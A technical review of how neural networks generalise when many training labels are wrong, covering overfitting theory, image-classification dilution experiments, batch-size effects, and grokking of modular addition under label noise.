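Wrong labels can even help a network generalise, although in the best-known recent example the original labels are all correct. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied inputs with two patches, one containing a weak signal and the other random noise. Ordinary gradient descent fits the labels by memorising the noise patches, and its error on new inputs stays at 24% or more. When they instead flipped a small, newly chosen share of the labels at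 every training step, the error fell almost to zero, given enough dimensions. Each noise patch belongs to a single example, so flipping that example's label partly undoes the memorisation, while all the examples keep reinforcing the signal.

This method deals with noise in the inputs. The flips are rare and temporary, so each example has its correct label at most steps. An error in a dataset is the same at every step, so it does not average out.

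### The smallest network that fits every label

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) showed in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* that choosing the simplest network that fits the data doesn't filter out the noise. They considered problems with two classes and networks in which every connection has a weight of 0 or 1, and asked how well a network generalises if it has the fewest weights needed to fit every label.

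Combining a network for the rule with another that records which labels are wrong gives a small network that fits every label. For N labels with noise rate η, recording the errors takes about N × H(η) bits, where H is the binary entropy, and Harel and colleagues proved that it takes about that many weights. The smallest network that fits every label therefore can't have many more weights than this.

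A second argument limits how bad such a small network can be. If a network disagrees with a fraction L of new noisy labels, it would match all N training labels by luck with probability (1−L)^N. To match them reliably, it has to take at least −N log₂(1−L) bits from the data. This can't exceed the roughly N × H(η) bits that its weights can hold, so with enough data

L ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(η)).

At 10% noise, H is 0.469 bits and the limit is 27.8%. This holds however the label errors depend on the inputs, as long as 10% of labels are wrong overall. But the limit applies to disagreement with the noisy labels. In the worst case, the network could be wrong on the 27.8% of inputs where it disagrees with the label and on another 10% where it matches a wrong label, so its clean error could be as high as 37.8%.

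For errors that are independent of the inputs, Harel and colleagues found the exact limit. The network disagrees with a fraction 2η(1−η) of noisy labels, which is 18% at 10% noise. Converting from noisy to clean labels gives

(0.18 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 10%.

The clean error therefore equals the noise rate. The same conversion turns the worst-case limit of 27.8% into about 22%, but the conversion is valid only when errors are independent, and in that case the true figure is already known to be 10%.

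The smallest network does no better than nearest-neighbour classification because it has no spare weights. Confining each error to one training input would take more weights, because the network would have to record exactly where that input is. It uses a more compact record instead, which can give any answer for inputs outside the training set and reverses the right answer for about 10% of them.

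Harel and colleagues proved the same limits for a network chosen at random from all those that fit the data, even if it is much larger than necessary. The proofs require at least 16 layers, yes-or-no inputs and a dataset with almost no repeated inputs. They don't cover networks trained by gradient descent.

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) measures a network's simplicity by the length of its shortest description. With clean labels, the simplest network that fits the data can learn an exact rule, such as which numbers are prime. For whole numbers up to a million, it needs many more than about 190 examples to do well on both primes and non-primes. If a share ρ of the labels is corrupted, the network's error is at most a constant multiple of ρ plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find this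 network.

### What the theory covers when most labels are wrong

An error equal to the noise rate may be tolerable at 10% noise, but not when most labels are wrong. If there are ten classes and only 20% of labels are correct, a tempered network of this kind gets only 20% of new inputs right, no better than copying a single noisy label. To find the rule, the network has to either avoid fitting the wrong labels or fit them benignly. In Rolnick and colleagues' main experiments, a complete fit was impossible because the same image appeared many times with contradictory labels, and a network gives each image only one answer.

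*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that some networks can learn the rule whenever labels are right more often than chance. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of labels are wrong. The proof covers networks whose class probabilities converge, on average, to the true frequencies of the noisy labels as the data grow without limit. The right class then gets the highest score because it is still the most common label.

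Earlier researchers had proved this kind of convergence for certain networks with fewer weights than training examples, and for one type of larger network trained with prescribed starting weights, step size and number of steps. A network with tempered overfitting doesn't meet the condition. The ordinary image networks that Priebe and colleagues tested lost accuracy only slowly until the noise neared the limit, although their training didn't enforce the condition.

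The theorem doesn't specify how many examples are needed, and for some rules the number could be impossibly large. For example, the theorem would still hold if a network learned a noisy parity over 100 bits only after training on most of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs many times each.

The table compares the noise rates that each result allows.

| Result | Kind of learner | Wrong labels allowed | Error on clean labels |
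|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak | One hidden layer, stopped early | 25% per cluster with two classes, 2.8% with ten | None near the cluster centres |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Flat boundary that fits every label, with far more features than examples | Below 50%, two classes | Tends to zero if the signal is strong enough |
| Harel and colleagues | Smallest or random network that fits every label | Below 50%, two classes | Equal to the noise rate if errors are independent |
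| Chatterjee and Sudijono | Network with the shortest description that fits every label | Useful only for a small share | At most proportional to the share of wrong labels |
| Priebe and colleagues | Networks whose probabilities converge | Below 90% with ten classes | Tends to the lowest possible with unlimited data |

Work on transformers, the networks behind most language models, has covered lower noise rates. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) studies when their overfitting is benign or harmful, but its experiments flip only 0.1% to 20% of labels. In the table, only the result by Priebe and colleagues allows most labels to be wrong. Experiments are therefore the main way to find out how many examples a real network needs at 80% or 90% noise.

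## Experiments on image classification with random labels

In the best-known experiments with mostly wrong labels, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) diluted three image datasets with random labels. At a dilution ratio of α, they added α randomly labeled examples for each clean one, so n clean examples became a training set of n(1+α). They measured accuracy on test images with clean labels.

The table shows the noisiest test on each dataset. The "information left" column, calculated from the mutual information formula, gives the information in all n(1+α) labels as a percentage of the information in n clean labels.

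| Dataset | α | Right labels | Information left | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 1.9% | Convolutional, 4 layers | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 15% | Residual, 101 layers | Over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 61% | Residual, 18 layers | Over 70% (top-5) |

A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, and a residual network is a deep version with shortcuts that skip layers. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five the network scores highest. ImageNet's labels kept most of their information because, with a thousand classes, the right label was still about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one. MNIST has the easiest images of the three datasets, but it was by far the harshest test of label noise.

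The experiments kept the number of correct labels fixed as the noise increased, which summaries of the results often omit. With all 60,000 MNIST training images as the clean set, the labels at α = 100 are equivalent to about 1,130 clean ones. Overwriting the original 60,000 labels until only 10.9% were right would have left the equivalent of 11 clean labels, or about one per digit. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining random ones.

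Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of network. At α = 100 on MNIST, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, got only 40% of new digits right. Networks with one to four ordinary hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly as the noise increased, and the convolutional network lost it most slowly. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer residual network was more robust to the noise than convolutional networks with four or six layers. The networks compared on each dataset had the same labels to learn from, so the differences in accuracy reflect how much each one learned from them.

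Rolnick and colleagues took this as evidence that larger networks tolerate more noise, but their networks also differed in design. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) varied network width and found that, in a wide range of settings with label noise, the test loss eventually rose again as the networks got wider. This happened with as little as 20% noise, although more data reduced the effect.

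### One fixed label per image

Rolnick and colleagues reused each image with contradictory labels, so their networks could not memorise all the labels. Guan and colleagues removed this barrier to memorisation in their MNIST experiment by giving each image a single label. They corrupted the labels once, before training started, so the errors could not average out over repeated passes through the data.

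Their network had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 32 units, and they trained it on 50,000 images. With clean labels, it got 1.01% of test digits wrong. When they changed half of the labels to a random wrong digit, the test error rose to only 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%, about a tenth of the error rate in the labels. The test error rose steeply only when more than 80% of the labels were wrong.

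With the same 80% noise, the accuracy of Baygorrea and Gomes's network peaked at 86.3% after about three passes through the data and then fell to 20.0%. After five passes, the network gave the correct digit for 83% of the mislabeled training images and reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels. It reproduced half of the wrong labels by about the 23rd pass and 96% by the 200th.

Their network had 669,706 weights and no convolutional layers. Guan and colleagues' network had at most about 50,000 weights, by a simple count, so it had less room to store 40,000 wrong labels. It also had convolutional layers, which are better suited to images. The two experiments can't show which difference mattered more. The 86.3% figure is also somewhat inflated, because finding the best moment to stop training required clean test labels.

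### Predicted and measured sample sizes

Rolnick and colleagues also varied the number of clean labels at several noise levels. Their convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST at α = 10, and about 10,000 at α = 50. Above these thresholds, more data improved accuracy only slightly. An 18-layer residual network showed a similar pattern on ImageNet.

In the two-class bounds, the number of labels needed grows as 1/λ². *Label Noise* supports the same scaling for several classes. With symmetric noise, if the best rule for the noisy labels is among the candidates, the rule with the fewest disagreements has an excess error of at most order

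(1/λ) √(V/n_total),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n_total is the number of labels and V measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. To keep this bound constant as λ falls, the total number of labels has to grow as 1/λ².

The next table applies this scaling and the information formula to the two MNIST thresholds. The last three rows are this report's calculations from the published figures, not Rolnick and colleagues' own.

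| | α = 10 | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels needed for 90% accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| All labels, clean and random | 22,000 | 510,000 |
| All labels multiplied by λ² | 182 | 196 |
| Clean equivalent, from mutual information | About 290 | About 365 |

The total number of labels grew 23-fold between the two noise levels, while 1/λ² grew 21.5-fold. The information formula predicts slightly slower growth, about 19-fold. Rolnick and colleagues described the same trend by saying that the number of clean labels had to increase slightly faster than α. This fits the theory, because if the total grows as 1/λ², the number of clean labels grows as 1/λ, or 1+α.

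The agreement is encouraging, but two rounded thresholds can't establish an exact power law. The larger set must also have reused images, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. In the formulas, every label counts as new evidence about the rule, but a second label for the same image may add less information than a label for a new one. Rolnick and colleagues checked that reused images work as well as new ones, but only with 2,500 clean labels.

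Guan and colleagues provide a more direct test. They found that 60,000 labels with 80% noise were equivalent to about 1,000 clean labels, close to the predicted 1,148. Their main experiment trained on only 50,000 of the images and used the rest to tune the network. If the comparison used the same split, the prediction falls to about 960, which is even closer to the measured value.

The full MNIST set at α = 100 has about the same clean equivalent, 1,130, and gave about the same accuracy, 91% against 91.8%. Its roughly six million labels were barely better than chance, while the other dataset had 50,000 or 60,000 labels that were right 20% of the time. But Rolnick and colleagues' network had reached 90% at α = 10 with the equivalent of only 290 clean labels. At α = 100 it had nearly four times as much information and did only slightly better, which suggests that it used the noisiest labels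 less efficiently.

### Effective batch size

One reason for this inefficiency is that noise weakens the useful part of each training step. Consider a new network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For each image of a seven that is labelled "seven", the gradient pushes the score for "seven" up by 0.9 units. For each image of a seven with any other label, it pushes the score down by 0.1. With clean labels, the average push is therefore 0.9. At α = 10, only 18.2% of the labels are right, and the average is

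0.182 × 0.9 − 0.818 × 0.1 = 0.082.

This is 0.9λ. The random differences between images don't shrink in the same way, because the push is still either +0.9 or −0.1, depending on the label.

A batch of 128 images contains about 13 sevens. The overall push is upwards only if at least two of them have the right label, and a simple calculation shows that 29% of batches have fewer than two. The push goes the wrong way in 55% of batches of 32, which contain about three sevens, and in 12% of batches of 256.

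Averaging over B examples divides the random part of the gradient by √B, while label noise multiplies the useful part by λ. The ratio of the useful part to the random part is then proportional to λ√B, so label noise has roughly the same effect as reducing the batch size from B to λ²B. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a smaller effective batch size. By this estimate, a batch of 128 at α = 10 is equivalent to about one example without label noise.

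They tested the idea by training a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256 images. Larger batches gave better accuracy under noise. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by using clean labels with a modified loss,

−log p_y − (α/K) Σ_k log p_k,

where y is the true class. Apart from a constant factor, this is the average loss that random labels would produce. Accuracy no longer fell as α increased, so the random fluctuations did the damage, and the change in the average loss did not. However, the simulation also gave the network the full information in every clean label. It therefore can't separate the harm from unsteady training steps from the harm of having too little data.

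Lower learning rates can partly replace larger batches, because a network that takes smaller steps averages over more of them. Rolnick and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the best learning rate fell as the noise increased. A rate of 1 worked best for clean labels but made training unstable once they added noise. In their main experiments, they kept the batch size at 128 and chose the best of several learning rates for each noise level.

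Large learning rates can help when each image has one fixed label. *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) trained residual networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with 20% and 40% label noise. The networks did not fit the mislabelled images at learning rates close to 0.1, but started to when the rate fell further. These results are compatible with Rolnick and colleagues' if a low rate helps by averaging out contradictory labels, which a network can't memorise anyway, and a high rate helps by making fixed labels harder to memorise.

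Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, measured the cancellation of gradients directly. They used GPT-2, a small language model that predicts the next word or word fragment (token), and replaced some correct tokens with random ones. Before training, the gradients from two correct examples had an average similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For two corrupted examples, the average was about 0.001. With half of the tokens corrupted, doubling the batch from four sequences to eight increased the size of the combined gradient by 88% for correct tokens but only 45% for corrupted ones. The increase would be 100% if the gradients were perfectly aligned and 41% if their directions were purely random.

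Full training runs with half of the tokens wrong required a batch twelve times larger to stay stable. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so random wrong tokens scatter far more widely than wrong labels among ten digits. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports a related pattern in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. During much of training, gradients from wrong CIFAR-10 labels were spread over more directions than gradients from correct ones. This example comes from a single run with 50% label noise.

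### Errors that favour one wrong class

Gradients from wrong labels cancel only if the labels differ from one another. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. With uniform noise, the right label makes up about 14.3% of the labels and each wrong one about 9.5%. They then skewed the noise in steps towards particular wrong digits, until the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the right one.

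When the noise favoured one wrong digit, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that digit was nearly as common a label as the right one. It made little difference whether the favoured digit was one that networks often confuse with the right one, one that they rarely confuse with it, or one chosen at random. Random choices seemed to hurt slightly more than confusable ones.

Peng and Jin found a similar collapse on CIFAR-10 when every error moved the label to the next class in the list. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was 87.99%, close to the 89.19% with errors spread over all the wrong classes. With half of the labels wrong, the next class was as common as the right one, and accuracy fell to 40.72%, against 85.35% with spread-out errors. Even a perfect learner could only guess between the two tied classes, which would give 50%.

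Skewed errors can substantially reduce accuracy long before a wrong label becomes as common as the correct one. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a text model on only 2,818 examples to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a request. Changing 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while changing 20% to the most confusable option lowered it by 7.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the errors agreeing with each other from the effect of their being plausible.

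Noisy examples do less harm when their images look unlike the ones the network has to classify. Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, and the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network fell by only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Randomly labelled white noise had no appreciable effect at any α they tried. A network can treat white noise differently from photographs, so contradictory labels on white noise need not affect how it classifies photographs. A large collection with many irrelevant images may therefore be easier to learn from than one would expect from its error rate.

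### Larger tests

In their main image experiments, Peng and Jin extended the dilution idea to larger datasets but used much less noise, adding at most one wrong label for every right one. They trained for longer to try to show each network the same number of correct labels. They used an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR and a vision transformer with 86 million weights for ImageNet. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-100 are subsets with 10 and 100 classes. The table gives test accuracy when errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

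| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | Full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 79.0% | 62.3% | 64.5% | 73.8% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 67.7% | 58.9% | 57.6% | 73.6% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 63.7% | 54.6% | 57.2% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 61.7% | 50.8% | 45.9% | 74.8% |

On full ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images, accuracy rose slightly when half of the labels were wrong. Peng and Jin attribute the gain to longer training, which they increased from 300 passes to 600. When they kept the total amount of training fixed, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.1%. They conclude that enough correct labels can outweigh random errors.

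Differences in training complicate the comparison with the smaller subsets. To stabilise training on ImageNet-100 with half of the labels wrong, Peng and Jin quadrupled the batch size and cut training to 150 passes. If a pass means one run through the dataset, as it usually does, that network saw far fewer correct labels than the one trained on clean data. Some of its 19-point drop in accuracy may therefore come from shorter training. ImageNet-10 gives better evidence that noise lowers accuracy more on small datasets, because the batch size stayed the same up to 33% noise and accuracy still fell by almost eight points.

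Peng and Jin also drew new errors during training, whereas Guan and colleagues fixed them in advance. Over 600 passes, an ImageNet picture would get its correct label about 300 times, while any particular wrong label would usually appear once or not at all. Counting the labels would therefore reveal the correct one for every training image. The same is true of CIFAR-10 after a few dozen passes, so its ten-point drop must come from how the network trained rather than from missing information.

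Image generators did much worse in the same study. Peng and Jin trained diffusion models, which turn random static into pictures, to produce an image of a requested CIFAR-10 class. According to a separate classifier, 94.1% of the pictures matched the request when the models were trained on clean labels, but only 40.6% did when half of the labels were wrong. Peng and Jin attribute this to a class label containing much less information than a whole picture.

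Most of the drop has a simpler explanation. If half of the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that has learned its training data perfectly will produce something else half of the time when asked for a cat. Multiplying the original 94.1% by the share of correct labels gives predictions of 85.5%, 72.4%, 62.7% and 47.0% at the four noise levels tested. The measured values were 84.2%, 69.9%, 57.9% and 40.6%. A classifier trained on the same labels can avoid reproducing these errors because it reports only the most likely class.

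Even moderate random noise can be harmful when some classes are rare. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) studied 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. They trained a small network on features from DINOv2, a large image model whose weights they left unchanged. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% with clean labels to 58.3% with 10% symmetric noise and 45.4% with 40%. When they instead changed 40% of the labels to similar classes, it fell only to 53.6%.

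This reverses Khan and Misri's result, probably because the classes differ so much in size. The dataset has 12,875 pictures of ordinary moles but only 239 of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. If 40% of all labels were switched at random to one of the other seven classes, about 1,430 pictures of other conditions would be labelled as dermatofibroma, along with only about 143 correct ones. The right label would still be the most common one for every kind of lesion, so unlimited data would reveal the rule. But with so few real examples of the rare class, a network can easily learn the wrong labels as part of the pattern.

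## Experiments on exact arithmetic rules with random labels

A network can recognise new photographs because they resemble the ones it has seen, so high accuracy doesn't prove that it has found an exact rule. A stricter test is modular addition, where the sum of two whole numbers wraps around at a fixed value, the modulus. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Adding one to either number always changes the answer, so copying the answer to a neighbouring sum never works.

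Every sum in modular addition has exactly one right answer, and researchers can check them all, since a modulus of 113 gives only 12,769 sums. They also know what the weights look like in a network that has learned the rule, so they can look for the rule in a network's weights even when its answers are wrong.

### How cosines pick out the answer

Suppose the two numbers are a and b and the modulus is p, an odd prime. A network can give each possible answer c the score

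Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the frequency k runs from 1 to (p−1)/2. For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ and largely cancel. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
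| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but with a modulus of 113 the top two scores could be as close as 1 and 0.998. Combining the frequencies makes the gap much larger.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, show how a network with one hidden layer can compute this score. Each hidden neuron has a frequency k and two phases, φ₁ and φ₂, which set where its waves start. The neuron adds cos A and cos B and squares the result, where A = 2πka/p + φ₁ and B = 2πkb/p + φ₂. The square contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A+B) + cos(A−B). The neuron's output weight for answer c is cos C, where C = 2πkc/p + φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying by this weight produces the term ½ cos(A+B−C),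 whose phases cancel to leave one of the cosines in the score. The other terms keep a random phase and average out over many neurons.

A network that has learned the rule therefore has periodic weights, and the phase of each neuron's output wave is the sum of its two input phases. With a modulus of 113, there are only 56 frequencies to find, whereas a parity over 100 bits could depend on any of 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of those bits.

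### Learning the rule after memorising the examples

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that a network can go from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after it has fitted its training set. They called this delayed jump grokking.

The network's internal representations change more gradually than its test accuracy. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the last hidden layer separated inputs with different answers. Across several tasks and types of network, roughly 5% to 50% of the total improvement in this separation on test inputs came before test accuracy began to jump.

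Grokking may be uncommon outside such tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it is typically limited to small algorithmic datasets. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that even on these datasets, grokking occurs consistently in a narrower range of model sizes as the prime number defining the task grows.

### Fitting the errors and still learning the rule

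Doshi and colleagues tested whether wrong labels prevent grokking. They used addition modulo 97, which gives 9,409 sums, and a network with 500 hidden neurons that square their inputs. They trained it on 10% to 90% of the sums and replaced up to 90% of the training labels with uniform random draws from all 97 answers. The results fell into several phases, including "inversion", in which accuracy is higher on new sums than on the training labels.

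| Phase | Reproduces the wrong training labels | Right on new sums | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Yes | Yes | No regularisation |
| Partial inversion | Some of them | Yes | Moderate regularisation, or plenty of data |
| Full inversion | No | Yes | Stronger regularisation |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Very noisy labels or very few examples |
| Forgetting or confusion | No | No | Too much regularisation |

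Regularisation methods discourage memorising. The main one here was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps pushing it up.

In one case, the network trained on half of the sums, with 35% of their labels redrawn at random. Without weight decay, it reproduced nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly every new sum right. Tempered overfitting, as seen in image networks, would have left it with about 65% accuracy on new sums. With strong weight decay, it matched only about 65% of the training labels, because it gave the right answers to the sums with wrong labels. With still stronger weight decay, it first learned the rule, then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

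To find the neurons responsible, Doshi and colleagues then scored each neuron by how concentrated its weights were on a few frequencies. In the coexistence phase, the neurons formed two groups, periodic and non-periodic. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong labels but stayed accurate on new sums. When they started with the most periodic, it lost the rule but still reproduced the wrong labels.

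Regularising with weight decay or dropout left few memorising neurons and many more periodic ones. Because dropout switches off random neurons during training, a memorised answer that depends on particular neurons can't survive it, while a rule shared by many neurons can. Batch normalisation, another form of regularisation, rescales each neuron's output and learns a multiplier for it. It left the memorising neurons in place but gave them smaller multipliers.

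These effects were less reliable in other networks. In transformers and networks with three layers of weights, only weight decay produced full inversion. Dropout mostly caused confusion, and batch normalisation allowed only coexistence. Training was also more sensitive to noise with cross-entropy than with the squared loss used in the main experiments.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how training selects frequencies. A frequency has a strength in each of a neuron's three sets of weights, two for the inputs and one for the output. Early in training, each strength grows roughly in proportion to the product of the other two, so a frequency that starts slightly ahead soon dominates the neuron. Weight decay eliminates frequencies that start too weak. Random labels multiply the growth rate by the signal share λ and add errors that average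 to zero.

In tests with a modulus of 113 and 10% random labels, the network needed some weight decay to learn the rule. Without it, the network fitted every training label but got essentially no new sums right. With a small amount, it learned the rule but also fitted the wrong labels. With five times that amount, it stopped fitting the wrong labels, and with ten times that amount, it learned nothing.

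### A rule hidden by 80% noise

In Doshi and colleagues' 35% case, most labels were still right. Liu and Lu went up to 80% wrong labels in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (2026). They used a modulus of 113 and trained on half of the sums (6,384) for 200,000 passes. Each wrong label was drawn at random from the other 112 answers. Their networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 neurons. Most used ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

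Once a network was large enough to fit every label, making it larger generally improved its accuracy on new sums, as in double descent. But under extreme noise, even large ReLU networks gave poor answers. Liu and Lu asked whether these networks had failed to learn the rule, or had learned it and then memorised errors that obscured it.

The researchers split each neuron's output weights into waves of different frequencies and found the strongest one. They kept only that frequency in the neuron's input and output weights, then tested the network again without further training. Even with 80% of the training labels wrong, the filtered network got nearly every new sum right. A second network built from the discarded frequencies still reproduced many of the wrong labels but did poorly on new sums.

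Two other checks support the conclusion that the rule was already in the weights. The two input phases of the filtered waves approximately added up to the output phase, as expected. Replacing the ReLU neurons after training with ones that square their input also preserved or improved accuracy on new sums, although the network had never trained with them.

The filter also helped a transformer, but less. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final layer raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered the share of wrong training labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

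Liu and Lu also tried a method that doesn't assume periodic weights. It ranks neurons by the largest effect each could have on the output, then keeps however many of the top-ranked neurons score best on a separate set of correctly labelled examples. This worked about as well as ranking neurons by how periodic they were on addition, and better on multiplication, but it improved accuracy much less than the frequency filter did. Removing whole neurons can't fully separate the rule from the errors if the same neurons carry both. In Doshi and colleagues' squaring network at 35% noise, however, removing neurons was enough.

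### How severe 80% noise is

With 113 possible answers, 80% noise is less severe than it sounds. The right answer makes up 20% of the labels and each wrong answer only 0.71%, so the right answer is 28 times as common as any wrong one, compared with 2.25 times on MNIST. The table compares three cases using the mutual information formula.

| Task and noise | Right label | Each wrong label | Noisy labels per clean one |
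|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, modulus 97, 35% redrawn | 65.4% | 0.36% | 2 |
| Addition, modulus 113, 80% wrong | 20% | 0.71% | 10 |
| MNIST, 80% wrong | 20% | 8.9% | 52 |

Liu and Lu's 6,384 noisy labels therefore carried about as much information as 610 clean ones, which would cover less than 5% of the addition table.

That is still far more labels than a learner would need if it only had to choose among rules of the form ua + vb + w modulo 113, where u, v and w are fixed whole numbers. There are about 1.4 million such rules. At 80% noise, no method could reliably identify the right one from fewer than about 30 labels, but about 120 would be enough for a learner that picked the rule contradicted by the fewest labels. The network had over 50 times that many and still needed the filter to give the right answers.

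### Which labels the network fits first

On image tasks, networks usually learn the shared pattern before they memorise the wrong labels, which is why early stopping works. In modular addition, however, Liu and Lu found that networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones at the start of training. This happened with several training algorithms when every step used the whole training set (full-batch training).

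Wang and colleagues explain this by counting matching labels in the addition table. Sums in the same row or column, here called neighbours, share one of their two numbers, so a training step on one also affects the others. If two neighbours have the same label, fitting one helps to fit the other. No answer appears twice in any row or column of a correct table, so a correct label can match only neighbours with random labels. If 10% of labels are random, a correct label has 0.2 matches on average. A random label has a 1 in 113 chance of matching each of its 224 neighbours, so it has about two matches on average.

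At 80% noise the averages would be about 2 and 1.6, so the initial advantage of wrong labels would be much smaller. This fits Liu and Lu's observation that the gap between right and wrong labels was widest at low noise.

Liu and Lu report the same order on MNIST, but their figures are weak evidence for it. With 5% noise, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after one full-batch step. A network that had memorised nothing would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels if it gave the right digit for only 2.86% of images and its mistakes were unrelated to those labels, because each mistake on a mislabelled image would have about a one-in-nine chance of matching the label. By the second step, the network matched 46.29% of the right labels and only 6.47% of the wrong ones.

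Networks can also learn an arithmetic rule before they memorise wrong answers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 ordinary additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. They focused on the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct digit for nearly all the wrongly labelled training sums, and it started to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. The first digit of an ordinary sum usually stays the same when one of the numbers changes slightly, so this task is closer to image recognition than modular addition is.

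Du and colleagues found that the network often still produced the right answer in a middle layer after memorising the wrong one. They tested this by applying the network's final output step to its intermediate layers. For the wrongly labelled sums, one middle layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. The last layer gave the correct digit close to 0% of the time and the memorised one close to 100%.

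### Reading true labels from networks that memorised noise

*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports a similar result in image networks. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on partly shuffled labels, in most cases until the networks fitted nearly all the labels, then tried to read the true classes from the internal layers. Their "80% corruption" redrew 80% of the labels from all the classes, including the correct one, so with ten classes about 72% of labels were wrong.

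Their reading method, or probe, uses the activity in one layer of the network. For each class, it finds the main directions in which that activity varies across the training images recorded with that label. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions best fit the activity the image produces. The probe used the same corrupted labels as the network. At 80% corruption on MNIST, it got more than 80% of new digits right, against 34% for the network's own output. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were about 75% and 25%.

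But the probe also learns from the data itself. It pools thousands of noisy labels, and similar images may produce similar activity even in an untrained network. A follow-up paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), found that the probe scored well above chance on untrained networks with random weights. For a residual network on CIFAR-10 with heavy label corruption, a probe on some early layers before training was more accurate than the network's own output ever was during training.

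Probes built with true labels are even harder to interpret. In the 2025 experiments, one such probe correctly identified 95% of new digits from a layer of a network trained on entirely random labels. Those labels contained no information about the digits, so the network could not have learned from them which digit each image showed. The result shows that the layer preserved the differences between images, and the probe learned from the true labels how to match them to digits.

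The follow-up provides better evidence about what training adds. In most of the networks, the probe's accuracy rose along with the network's own accuracy early in training, then fell less than the network's as the network memorised the wrong labels. The researchers also built a simpler probe from the corrupted labels and wrote it into the network's final layer. In many cases, this improved the network's answers without further training. Similarly, Chou and colleagues found that a newly fitted final layer in an image network trained with label noise was more accurate on clean labels than the one the network had learned.

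### Whether a hidden rule counts as learned

Liu and Lu's networks had probably learned modular addition at 80% noise. The frequency filter contains no sums or labels. It keeps one wave from each neuron, with the phases that training produced. In an untrained network these phases would be unrelated, so the useful terms would cancel and the filtered network would do no better than guessing. The information about how to add must therefore have come from training.

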